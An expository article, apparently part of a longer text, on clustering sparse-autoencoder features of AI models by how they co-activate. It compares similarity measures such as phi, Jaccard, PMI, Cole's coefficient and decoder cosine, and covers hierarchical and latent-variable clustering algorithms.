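# Variable clustering of AI model features, and whether it separates redundant from distinct concepts

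## Features inside a model and what it means to cluster them

Variable clustering is a family of statistical methods that group the columns of a data table by how they vary together. Psychologists have applied it to questionnaires and biologists to genes. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have begun to produce tables of the same kind. Each row is a piece of text or an image that went through a model, and each column is a *feature*, a unit that a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has extracted from the model's internal numbers. Such a table can have millions of columns, many of them alike, so grouping them is a natural thing to try. The groups are harder to interpret, partly because of what a feature is.

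### From neurons to features

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the *activation*, for every image or, in a language model, for every token (a word or part of one). Each position in that vector is, roughly, a neuron. A *concept* is a property of the input or of the computation that a person could name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe neurons in language models as typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many concepts at once.

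*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of neurons responding to more than one concept. One is little more than a choice of axes. If a network stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both concepts. No information is lost, and rotating the axes back gives each concept its own axis.

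The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, with strength *t*, the projection onto its own direction is *t* and the projection onto each of the others is −*t*/2. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the concept exactly. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the input can't be distinguished from one that contains none of them. Superposition therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

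A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of a standard design on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. For feature number *j*, the encoder computes

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot a + c_j)$$

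and the decoder then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\, d_j .$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, a vector of $n$ numbers, and $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt one. The dictionary holds $m$ features, usually many more than $n$. The vector $w_j$ contains the encoder weights of feature $j$, and $c_j$ is its bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature's value $h_j$ is never negative. The feature *fires* when $h_j$ is above zero, and the bias shifts the threshold for firing. The decoder multiplies the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector $d_j$, by $h_j$ and adds the result to the sum. The vector $b$ is a fixed offset.

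Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j \lVert d_j\rVert .$$

The squared distance penalises poor rebuilding. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of features, so most features stay at zero on any one input. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values.

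Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and their sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest dictionary fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while one in the smallest fires on popular tourist attractions in general, including the bridge. Many other features have no such clear description, so the words "feature" and "concept" are not interchangeable. A feature is a column of numbers that may or may not match a single concept.

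According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the encoder controls when a feature fires and the decoder direction specifies what it represents. The equations don't require features that fire on the same inputs to have similar decoder directions, or the reverse.

### The table, by rows and by columns

Running many inputs through the model and its SAE, and recording every $h_j$, produces a table with one row per input and one column per feature. The analyst chooses what counts as an input. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used whole documents and filled each cell with the feature's highest value on any token in the document. Their table had 65,536 columns. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a table with 106,360 driving scenes as rows and 384 features as columns. Before clustering,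 the researchers removed 125 features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for a reliable correlation, and one that fired on more than half. Features that rarely or never fire are common. In the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

A toy table, with invented values, is enough to show the two ways of clustering.

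| Input | Question-and-answer layout | Software | Bridges | Tourist sights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread on a Python error | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forum thread on a printer driver | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel guide to the Golden Gate Bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Diary entry about Tower Bridge | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Engineering report on a motorway bridge | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Clustering the rows groups similar inputs. The two forum threads form one group and the three texts about bridges form another, with the engineering report a little apart. This is the familiar kind of clustering, used to sort customers or patients into types.

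Clustering the columns groups features that vary together. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns do so. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and near 0 when they have no linear relation. "Question-and-answer layout" and "software", the pair from the forums, have a correlation above 0.99. "Bridges" and "tourist sights", the pair from the travel writing, are less tightly related, with a correlation of 0.68.

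The more strongly correlated pair is the more surprising one, because a layout and a subject matter are clearly different concepts. They correlate here only because both texts about software come from forums. If we add a sixth row for a cookery column that answers readers' letters, with a 4 under the layout feature and zeros elsewhere, the correlation drops from above 0.99 to 0.65, even though the model and its features haven't changed.

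Real tables contain the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues clustered documents by the features present in them and also looked for pairs of features that often appeared in the same documents although their labels had little in common. In a sample of 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, question-and-answer features often appeared with software features, and biographical features with features for category labels. Reading the documents showed that the software texts were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and that the biographies were Wikipedia articles, which carry lists of categories. In a set of internet comments, the same search found features for offensive language alongside features for race, gender and religion. This co-occurrence is useful to know about the comments, but it is not a reason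 to treat the features as one.

### Where the method came from

Variable clustering has older uses in fields with many measurements and no obvious order among them. *ClustVarLV* (Vigneau, Chen and Qannari, 2015) applies it to a French survey of 559 people with 31 psychological items about eating and self-esteem. The clustering recovered exactly the five blocks that the survey's designers had used to organise the items. The paper also clusters the scores that wine professionals gave to 21 Loire wines on many sensory descriptors. In gene-expression studies, biologists group genes whose activity rises and falls together across tissue samples. The review *Clustering Algorithms* calls this "guilt by association", because genes in a group may share a function or a control mechanism. These uses have two main purposes. One is to remove duplicates, and *ClustOfVar* (Chavent, Kuentz and colleagues,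 2011) suggests that an analyst may keep one variable from each group and drop the rest. The other is to find an underlying factor by computing a *cluster component*, a single variable that best represents the whole group. SAS's *Overview* of its VARCLUS procedure gives the example of a 50-item educational test that the software divides into five subtests, each with its own score.

The two purposes suit different data. In a light spectrum, measurements at neighbouring wavelengths carry more or less the same information, as Vigneau and colleagues point out, so one can often replace another. When Chavent and colleagues cluster the ten decathlon events using 41 athletes' results, discus and shot put fall in the same cluster. The two events presumably draw on some of the same strengths, and the cluster is evidence of that shared factor, but neither event makes the other redundant.

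The researchers could tell which case they were in because they had knowledge from outside the table. They knew what a discus is, and somebody had written the survey questions. An SAE's columns start without labels. People, or more often other language models, add them later by looking at inputs on which a feature fires, which is partly the same evidence that the clustering uses.

### Redundant in firing, in direction or in effect

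A feature is redundant if another could replace it, and SAE features can be redundant in three ways. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate measure of similarity for each.

Two features are redundant in firing when they fire on the same inputs, in the same proportions. For example, one feature might fire at every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge and add a direction for bridges, while another fires at the same mentions and adds a direction for San Francisco. Either column predicts the other perfectly, yet deleting one would remove something from the rebuilt activation. Zhang and Wang argue that training discourages such exact matches, because the SAE could merge the two features into one whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs, with the same reconstruction and a smaller sparsity penalty. If so, perfectly matched columns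 should be rare in a well-trained SAE, and most high correlations should come from features whose firing overlaps heavily but not exactly.

Features are redundant in direction when they add similar vectors to the SAE's reconstruction. Zhang and Wang found such a pair in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One feature fires on the definite article, "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The standard training objective does not directly penalise similar directions, so this redundancy can persist.

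Features are redundant in effect when they change the model's output in the same way. For example, one feature might fire at the end of a question and another at the end of a list item. Their directions might be quite different, but both make a line break more likely as the next token. Suvorikova and colleagues show geometrically how the later layers of a model can turn two perpendicular directions into the same change in the output.

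Whether two features seem to have similar effects depends on how the effects are measured. Zhang and Wang took their two determiner features and added each direction, at equal length, to activations where neither feature was firing. Both additions raised the model's score for the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall changes in output had a cosine of 0.94. Suvorikova and colleagues measure what each feature does where it normally fires, by removing its own contribution and comparing the resulting changes input by input. On that measure, two features that never fire together have a similarity of zero, whatever their directions, because on any given input at least one of the removals changes nothing. The determiner features, which fired together seven times, would presumably score close to zero too, even though adding either direction to the model has nearly the same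 effect.

Whether two features fire together does not determine how similar their directions are. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that an SAE can rebuild every activation exactly even if two of its features have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together. The first case arises when one feature is split into two copies that fire on different inputs.

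This matters for variable clustering because the table of inputs by features records only the values $h_j$, not the decoder directions or the effects on the output. Correlating its columns would never have grouped the two determiner features. Correlation can also miss a concept spread over several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* examines concepts that vary along a curve or surface, as a date or a temperature might, and finds that SAEs divide them among many features, each covering a small stretch. Neither ordinary correlation between firing strengths nor similarity of decoder direction recovered those groups, but a measure of how often one feature fires given that another does worked better.

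Correlation can group features for at least three reasons. The features may be parts of one concept, and an analyst should study them as a unit. They may be duplicates, in which case one can stand in for the rest. Or they may be separate concepts that occur together in this collection of inputs, like the forum layout and the software, and merging them would erase a distinction that the model may well use. The table looks much the same in all three cases, so the central question about clustering SAE features is what further evidence can distinguish them.

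## Measuring how alike two features are

To group the columns of a table, an analyst needs a measure of how alike any two columns are. Researchers use several measures for SAE features, and they can give completely different results for the same pair. Most use only the table and compare either how strongly two features fire or just when they fire. Decoder cosine uses the SAE's weights instead.

### How strongly features fire

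The Pearson correlation is the usual starting point. If $E[\cdot]$ is the average over all inputs in the table, the correlation between features $j$ and $k$ is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]-E[h_j]\,E[h_k]}{\sqrt{\left(E[h_j^2]-E[h_j]^2\right)\left(E[h_k^2]-E[h_k]^2\right)}} .$$

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when high values of one feature tend to occur with high values of the other. Dividing by the two standard deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1, whatever the scale of each feature.

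The uncentred activation cosine leaves out the subtraction of averages:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}} .$$

Suvorikova and colleagues use this to measure how similarly two features fire. Since an SAE's values are never negative, the measure ranges from 0, for features that never fire on the same input, to 1, for features whose values are always in the same proportion.

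In the toy table of five texts, "bridges" and "tourist sights" have a correlation of 0.68 and a cosine of 0.82. These differ because both features fire on about half the rows, so their averages are far from zero. For rare features the difference almost disappears. A feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs satisfies $E[h]^2 \le p\,E[h^2]$. If two features each fire on 1% of inputs, subtracting the averages therefore lowers the numerator of the correlation by at most 1% of $\sqrt{E[h_j^2]E[h_k^2]}$.

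### When features fire

Many researchers ignore the strengths and record only whether each feature fired. Four counts then contain all the information about a pair:

| | Feature *k* fires | Feature *k* silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature *j* fires** | $n_{11}$ | $n_{10}$ |
| **Feature *j* silent** | $n_{01}$ | $n_{00}$ |

Let $N$ be the total number of inputs, $p_j$ and $p_k$ the fractions on which each feature fires, and $p_{jk} = n_{11}/N$ the fraction on which both do. The phi coefficient is

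$$\phi_{jk} = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{p_{jk}-p_j p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}} .$$

The second form is easier to interpret. If the features were independent, they would fire together on a fraction $p_j p_k$ of inputs, and phi would be zero. *smartcor* (2026) includes a proof that phi equals the Pearson correlation of two columns of zeros and ones. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, say that Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations also reduce to phi for binary columns.

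Jaccard overlap counts only the inputs on which at least one of the features fires, and gives the share of them on which both do:

$$J_{jk} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} .$$

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) applies several related similarity measures to SAE features. The overlap coefficient divides $n_{11}$, the number of inputs on which both features fire, by the number on which the rarer feature fires. The simple matching coefficient, $(n_{11}+n_{00})/N$, also counts inputs on which neither fires as agreement.

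Conditional co-activation is the probability that one feature fires given that another does:

$$P(k \mid j) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}} .$$

This measure is the only one here that depends on the order of the two features, which makes it useful for hierarchies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to link general image features to specific ones. For example, a feature for tennis should fire whenever one for tennis rackets does, but many tennis pictures might show no racket.

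Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate expected by chance, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{jk} = \log\frac{p_{jk}}{p_j p_k} .$$

The ordinary mutual information is the average of this kind of log ratio over all four cells of the table, weighted by how often each cell occurs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides it by $\sqrt{H_j H_k}$, where $H_j = -p_j\log p_j-(1-p_j)\log(1-p_j)$ is the entropy of feature $j$, a measure of how unpredictable its firing is, and then links the 1% of feature pairs with the highest scores. All these measures ignore the other features, unlike Ising couplings, which estimate the link between two features after allowing for the rest.

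### Two worked examples

Suppose a table has 100,000 rows. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on 100 of them (0.1%). A feature for bridges in general fires on 1,000 (1%), including those 100.

| | Bridges fires | Bridges silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Golden Gate fires** | 100 | 0 |
| **Golden Gate silent** | 900 | 99,000 |

The phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{100\times 99{,}000 - 0\times 900}{\sqrt{100\times 99{,}900\times 1{,}000\times 99{,}000}} \approx 0.31 .$$

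The Jaccard overlap is 100/1,000, or 0.1. By either measure, the two features look weakly related at best. Yet the bridge feature fires every time the Golden Gate feature does, so the conditional probability of the bridge feature given the Golden Gate feature is 1. The probability of the Golden Gate feature given the bridge feature is 0.1.

A feature for French text and one for German text might each fire on 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs, but never on the same input.

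| | German fires | German silent |
|---|---|---|
| **French fires** | 0 | 1,000 |
| **French silent** | 1,000 | 98,000 |

Here

$$\phi = \frac{0\times 98{,}000 - 1{,}000\times 1{,}000}{1{,}000\times 99{,}000} \approx -0.01 .$$

Two unrelated features with the same firing rates would fire together on about ten inputs and have a phi of zero. The French and German features never fire together, but this lowers phi by only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

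The next table gives all these measures for the two examples, for a pair of features that always fire together, and for an independent pair. It also includes Cole's coefficient, an older measure from ecology.

| Measure | Always together, 1% each | Nested, 0.1% within 1% | Independent, 1% each | Never together, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Cosine of firing records | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0 |
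| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Conditional co-activation, each way | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 and 0 |
| PMI, in bits | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 | −∞ |
| Normalised mutual information | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Simple matching | 1 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Cole's coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Simple matching is nearly useless for rare features, because neither feature fires on nearly all inputs. PMI clearly separates the nested pair and the exclusive pair from the independent one, but it doesn't distinguish a nested pair from a perfect match. Whenever the rarer feature fires only when the more common one does, PMI equals $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the rate of the more common feature, regardless of how often the rarer one fires. Conditional co-activation distinguishes the two cases if the analyst looks at the probabilities in both directions. The larger of the two probabilities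 is the overlap coefficient, which is 1 for both the nested pair and the perfect match.

### Why phi stays low

The value of 0.31 for the nested pair is the highest that any two features with those firing rates can reach. Two features can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires at all, so $p_{jk}$ is at most the smaller of $p_j$ and $p_k$. If $j$ is the rarer feature, setting $p_{jk}=p_j$ in the formula for phi gives

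$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{p_j(1-p_k)}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_j(1-p_k)}{p_k(1-p_j)}} .$$

At the other extreme, the features never fire together. This is possible whenever $p_j+p_k\le 1$, and setting $p_{jk}=0$ then gives

$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_j\,p_k}{(1-p_j)(1-p_k)}} .$$

If the rates add up to more than 1, the features must overlap on at least $p_j+p_k-1$ of the inputs, and the lower bound is $-\sqrt{(1-p_j)(1-p_k)/(p_jp_k)}$. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) states the same bounds and notes that the correlation can take the full range from −1 to 1 only when both rates are one half.

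For rare features the bounds are roughly $\sqrt{p_j/p_k}$ and $-\sqrt{p_jp_k}$. Some methods join features whose correlation exceeds a threshold $t$. Because of the upper bound, a pair can reach that threshold only if the more common feature fires less than about $1/t^2$ times as often as the rarer one, regardless of how their firings overlap. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates must be within a factor of four of each other, and with 0.7, within a factor of about two. With 0.9, the more common feature must fire less than about 25% more often than the rarer one.

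The maximum possible phi is below 1 when one feature is rarer than the other, as is usually the case with a specific concept and the general one it belongs to. Two features that each fire on 0.01% of inputs have a phi of 1 if they fire on exactly the same inputs, so rarity alone doesn't lower the maximum.

The lower bound of phi, by contrast, depends on how rare the features are, and SAE features are often very rare. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. On an average token, about 35 of the 768 features in the smallest SAE fired, compared with about 44 of the 98,304 in the largest, so the average firing rate fell from 4.6% to 0.045%. For two features at the average rate, the lowest possible phi is −0.048 in the smallest SAE and −0.00045 in the largest.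 These values are too close to zero for any threshold to pick out mutually exclusive features.

Counting over longer stretches of text raises the firing rates. Li and colleagues treat two features as firing together if both fire somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature that fired on 0.1% of tokens at random would appear in about 23% of blocks, although real features presumably appear in fewer, since their firings tend to bunch together. The higher rates let phi take a wider range of values, but two features may now count as firing together because they suit the same document, even if they never fire on the same token.

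### What a low value means

Pohle and colleagues conclude that phi is unsuitable for measuring dependence. They call two events perfectly dependent if the rarer one never happens without the other, but phi reaches 1 only if the events are identical. They illustrate the difference with figures from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, when 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi for vaccination and recovery is only 0.23.

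Cole's coefficient, one of the measures they recommend instead, gives 0.83. It divides the covariance by the largest value that the two rates allow. When the covariance is positive, the formula is

$$C_{jk} = \frac{p_{jk}-p_jp_k}{\min(p_j,p_k)-p_jp_k} ,$$

and when it is negative, the denominator is the size of the most negative value possible. Nested features therefore always score 1, and features that never fire together score −1.

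For SAE features, the choice of measure depends on what the groups are for. An analyst who wants to remove duplicates needs a measure of equality, and phi is a reasonable one. The bridge feature can't replace the Golden Gate feature, so phi should be low for that pair. An analyst who wants to collect all the parts of one concept has a better reason to avoid phi, since it separates the general feature from the specific ones.

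A middling phi is also ambiguous. Two features that each fire on 1% of inputs and share about a third of their firings have a phi of 0.31, the same as a nested pair in which one feature fires only when the other does, and a tenth as often. Jaccard overlap does a little better, at 0.19 for the partial overlap and 0.10 for the nested pair, but it ranks the nested pair lower. The two conditional probabilities, which measure how often each feature fires when the other does, distinguish the two cases. They are both about 0.32 for the partial overlap, and 1 and 0.1 for the nested pair.

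When a measure reaches its extremes easily, a few chance events can produce an extreme score. Two unrelated features that each fire at the average rate of Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary would fire together about once in five million tokens. In a sample of one million tokens, they would most likely never fire together, giving them a Cole's coefficient of −1 and a PMI of minus infinity. Their phi would be close to zero, which is more accurate for unrelated features. Similarly, a feature that fires only twice in the sample, both times alongside a common one, gets a conditional co-activation of 1.

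Using strengths instead of firing records removes the ceiling, but the correlation then depends on which inputs activate the more common feature strongly. If the Golden Gate feature has the value 1 whenever it fires, and the general bridge feature has the value 10 on the 100 shared inputs and 1 on the other 900, their Pearson correlation is 0.96. If the general feature's values are swapped, so that it has the value 1 on the shared inputs and 10 on the other 900, the correlation is 0.03. Phi is the same in both cases because each feature still fires on the same inputs.

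Real SAEs seem to lean towards the lower value. In the image SAEs that Grandien and colleagues examined, when a specific feature fired more strongly, the general one tended to fire more weakly. They measured this with a rank correlation over only the inputs on which at least one of the specific features fired, so that the many inputs on which no features fire would not affect the result.

### Negative correlations

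Clustering algorithms usually work with a dissimilarity, which is small for similar pairs. The two common ways to compute one from a correlation $r$ are $1-r$ and $1-|r|$, which treat negative correlations in opposite ways. If the questionnaire items "I feel calm" and "I feel anxious" have a correlation of −0.9, their dissimilarity is 1.9 under $1-r$, close to the maximum of 2, so they end up in different groups. Under $1-|r|$ it is 0.1, so they end up in the same group. A psychologist looking for the factor behind the answers would probably prefer the second result, because both items measure anxiety, but in opposite directions.

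Similarly, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an SAE often uses two features for the opposite ends of one axis, because $h_j$ can't be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) looks for these antipodal pairs by checking whether the cosine between two features' encoder weights and the cosine between their decoder directions are both close to −1. Using $1-|r|$ seems an obvious way to group each pair together.

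The measure $1-|r|$ places two features that never fire together close to each other only if they fire often. The correlation of such a pair lies between $\phi_{\min}$ and zero, even when it is calculated from activation strengths. If each feature fires on 40% of inputs, phi is −0.67, and $1-|r|$ puts them fairly close together, at 0.33. If each fires on 1%, their dissimilarity is 1.01 under $1-r$ and 0.99 under $1-|r|$, nearly the same as the value of 1 that unrelated features have under both. The choice between the two measures therefore hardly matters for rare features, and decoder directions are much better evidence of an antipodal pair.

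Whether to put the two ends in one cluster also depends on the purpose. They describe one axis, so it makes sense to study them together. But they aren't redundant, because replacing one with the other would push the rebuilt activation in the opposite direction.

### Decoder cosine and firing can disagree

The cosine between two decoder directions is

$$\cos(d_j,d_k) = \frac{d_j\cdot d_k}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d_k\rVert} .$$

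This measure requires only the trained SAE and no inputs, so it takes little compute even for large dictionaries. It takes less than causal similarity, which compares features' effects on the model's output and so requires running the model with features removed. It is also loosely related to meaning. Zhang and Wang compared it with the similarity between explanations of the features, which a language model had written from examples of their firing, and found a rank correlation of 0.42.

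In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues proved that neither decoder cosine nor activation cosine constrains the other. They did this by constructing one pair of features for each extreme.

Two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. Suppose every activation is $a = z\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $z$ varies between inputs. One feature fires when $0 < z \le 2$ and the other when $z > 2$, each with value $z$. Both have decoder direction $g$, so whichever one fires reconstructs the activation exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation cosine is 0.

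For the opposite extreme, let $a = z\,(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One feature has direction $g_1$, the other has direction $g_2$, and both always fire with value $z$. Their contributions again sum to the activation, but the decoder cosine is now 0 and the activation cosine is 1.

Both cases are possible, but ordinary training treats them differently. Merging the second pair into a single feature with direction $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ would cut the sparsity penalty from $2z$ to about $1.4z$, while merging the first pair would leave it at $z$.

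*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE's decoder can learn a direction that matches a concept well even though the encoder almost never selects that feature, because only a few features fire at a time and others are usually selected instead.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) produced a milder form of the first case in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained on artificial data generated from a tree of concepts, in which a specific concept appears only together with its general one. A standard SAE learned a general feature that did not fire when any of the specific features fired, so its activation cosine with each of them is zero. Their decoder directions were still similar. If the two underlying concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, the specific feature's direction combines them, and its cosine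 with the general feature's direction is 0.71.

Leask and colleagues, however, found that decoder cosine and activation similarity agree well. They compared features from the 768-feature GPT-2 SAE with features from the 1,536-feature one. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87). In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both features fired strongly on the same inputs. They used decoder cosine for the rest of their work because it agreed with activation similarity and takes less compute.

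Both results can hold because Leask and colleagues compared features across two different SAEs. Each SAE has to reconstruct the same activations separately, and its sparsity penalty doesn't depend on which features are active in the other. If both SAEs have a feature for the same direction, both need it on the same inputs. Within a single SAE, two features with the same direction are alternatives, so using one usually removes the need for the other.

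Activation cosine and decoder cosine can differ widely when a feature splits. For example, a larger SAE might replace one feature of a small SAE with two that have the same decoder direction as the original. If the two fire on different inputs and each accounts for half of the original's total squared strength, a formula from Suvorikova and colleagues gives each an activation cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with the original. The two have an activation cosine of 0 with each other. The decoder cosine is 1 for all three pairs.

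Measurements within single SAEs fit this account. Zhang and Wang examined pairs of features with closely aligned decoder directions in many SAEs. On average, 21.5% of the pairs fired at largely separate positions in the text. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other also fired. Their two determiner features belong to the first group, with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.019. These two features' encoder weights have a cosine of 0.21, so the features activate under quite different conditions.

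Within one SAE, similarity in decoder direction and joint firing still tend to agree. Li and colleagues found that features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had a higher phi with their nearest neighbours in decoder direction than with random features. The tendency was weaker in the model's first layer than in a middle one. But they counted two features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, so features that fire on different tokens in a block would also contribute to the tendency.

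How much features overlap also depends on how the SAE was trained. Grandien and colleagues tested one type of SAE that picks its features one after another, which discourages similar features from firing together. They trained it on the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they linked its features by conditional co-activation, their usual filtering removed every link. A cosine-based measure produced a hierarchy, but it had no sensible order from general to specific.

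A decoder-cosine threshold that identifies the same feature in two SAEs therefore can't simply be reused to find duplicates within one SAE. Two features in the same SAE with a high cosine may equally well divide a concept's inputs between them, and a near-zero correlation between their columns would not rule that out.

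## Algorithms that group correlated variables

A similarity measure gives one number for each pair of features. A clustering algorithm uses those numbers to group the features, and different algorithms can produce different groups from the same numbers. An example with four features is small enough to work through the main methods by hand. In this example, features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C and D 0.6, and every other pair 0.1.

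| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **D** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

### Merging the closest groups

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each join is the dissimilarity between the two groups it merged. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the final groups.

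This requires a dissimilarity between groups as well as between features. If $d_{jk}=1-r_{jk}$ is the dissimilarity between two features, the three usual rules for groups $G$ and $H$ are

$$d_{\text{single}}=\min_{j\in G,\,k\in H} d_{jk},\qquad d_{\text{complete}}=\max_{j\in G,\,k\in H} d_{jk},\qquad d_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{|G||H|}\sum_{j\in G}\sum_{k\in H} d_{jk}.$$

Single linkage uses the closest pair across the two groups, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. In the example, A and B merge at 0.2, and C and D at 0.4. All four dissimilarities between these two groups are 0.9, so the last merge happens at 0.9 under any of the rules. The jump from 0.4 to 0.9 suggests stopping at two groups.

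The rules give different results if B and C have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Complete linkage still joins the two groups at 0.9, and average linkage joins them at 0.8. Single linkage joins them at 0.5, only slightly higher than the merge of C and D, because it uses only the closest pair between the groups.

Single linkage can lead to *chaining*. A feature for bridges might correlate with one for rivers, rivers with fishing, and fishing with trout recipes. Single linkage can put all four in one group, although bridges and trout recipes are unrelated. The same thing happens when an analyst links every pair of features whose correlation exceeds a threshold and treats each connected component, a set of features joined by some path of links, as a group. These are the same groups that single linkage gives when its tree is cut at the corresponding height. *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering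 with Exponential Family* (2015) points out that building a single-linkage tree amounts to finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the features.

In large tables, chaining tends to produce one huge group and many tiny ones. *Two-Dimensional Structural Characterization of Music Genre Communities in Playlist Co-occurrence Networks* (2026) links artists who appear together in playlists often enough to pass a threshold. One of its networks has 4,374 artists in 685 connected components. The largest component contains 63.5% of the artists, and most of the others contain two or three.

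But a single concept can be spread across a chain of features. If an SAE covers the years of a century with many features, each for a short stretch, neighbouring features may fire together while the features for 1910 and 1990 never do. Complete linkage, which requires every pair in a cluster to be close, would split this chain, while single linkage would keep it whole. Complete linkage would also break up the feature families described in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which specific features all fire with a general one but rarely with each other.

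### Clustering around latent variables

The linkage rules compare pairs and don't produce a variable that represents the group. Clustering around latent variables (CLV), which Evelyne Vigneau and El Mostafa Qannari introduced in 2003, looks for the groups and their cluster components together. Let $x_j$ be the column of feature $j$, with its average subtracted, and let $c_k$ be the component of group $G_k$, scaled to have variance 1. CLV chooses the groups and components that maximise one of two totals:

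$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j\in G_k}\mathrm{cov}^2(x_j,c_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j\in G_k}\mathrm{cov}(x_j,c_k).$$

The squared version, $T$, gives *directional* groups, in which features may vary in the same or opposite directions. The plain version, $S$, gives *local* groups, whose members should rise and fall together. Analysts usually scale the columns to variance 1 first, which turns the covariances into correlations.

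For directional groups, the best component is the group's first principal component, the weighted sum of its columns that captures as much of their variance as possible. The variance it captures is the largest eigenvalue of the group's correlation matrix, written $\lambda_1$, so $T$ is the sum of these eigenvalues over the groups. Merging $G$ and $H$ lowers $T$ by

$$\Delta=\lambda_1(G)+\lambda_1(H)-\lambda_1(G\cup H),$$

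and the hierarchical version of CLV makes the cheapest merge at each step.

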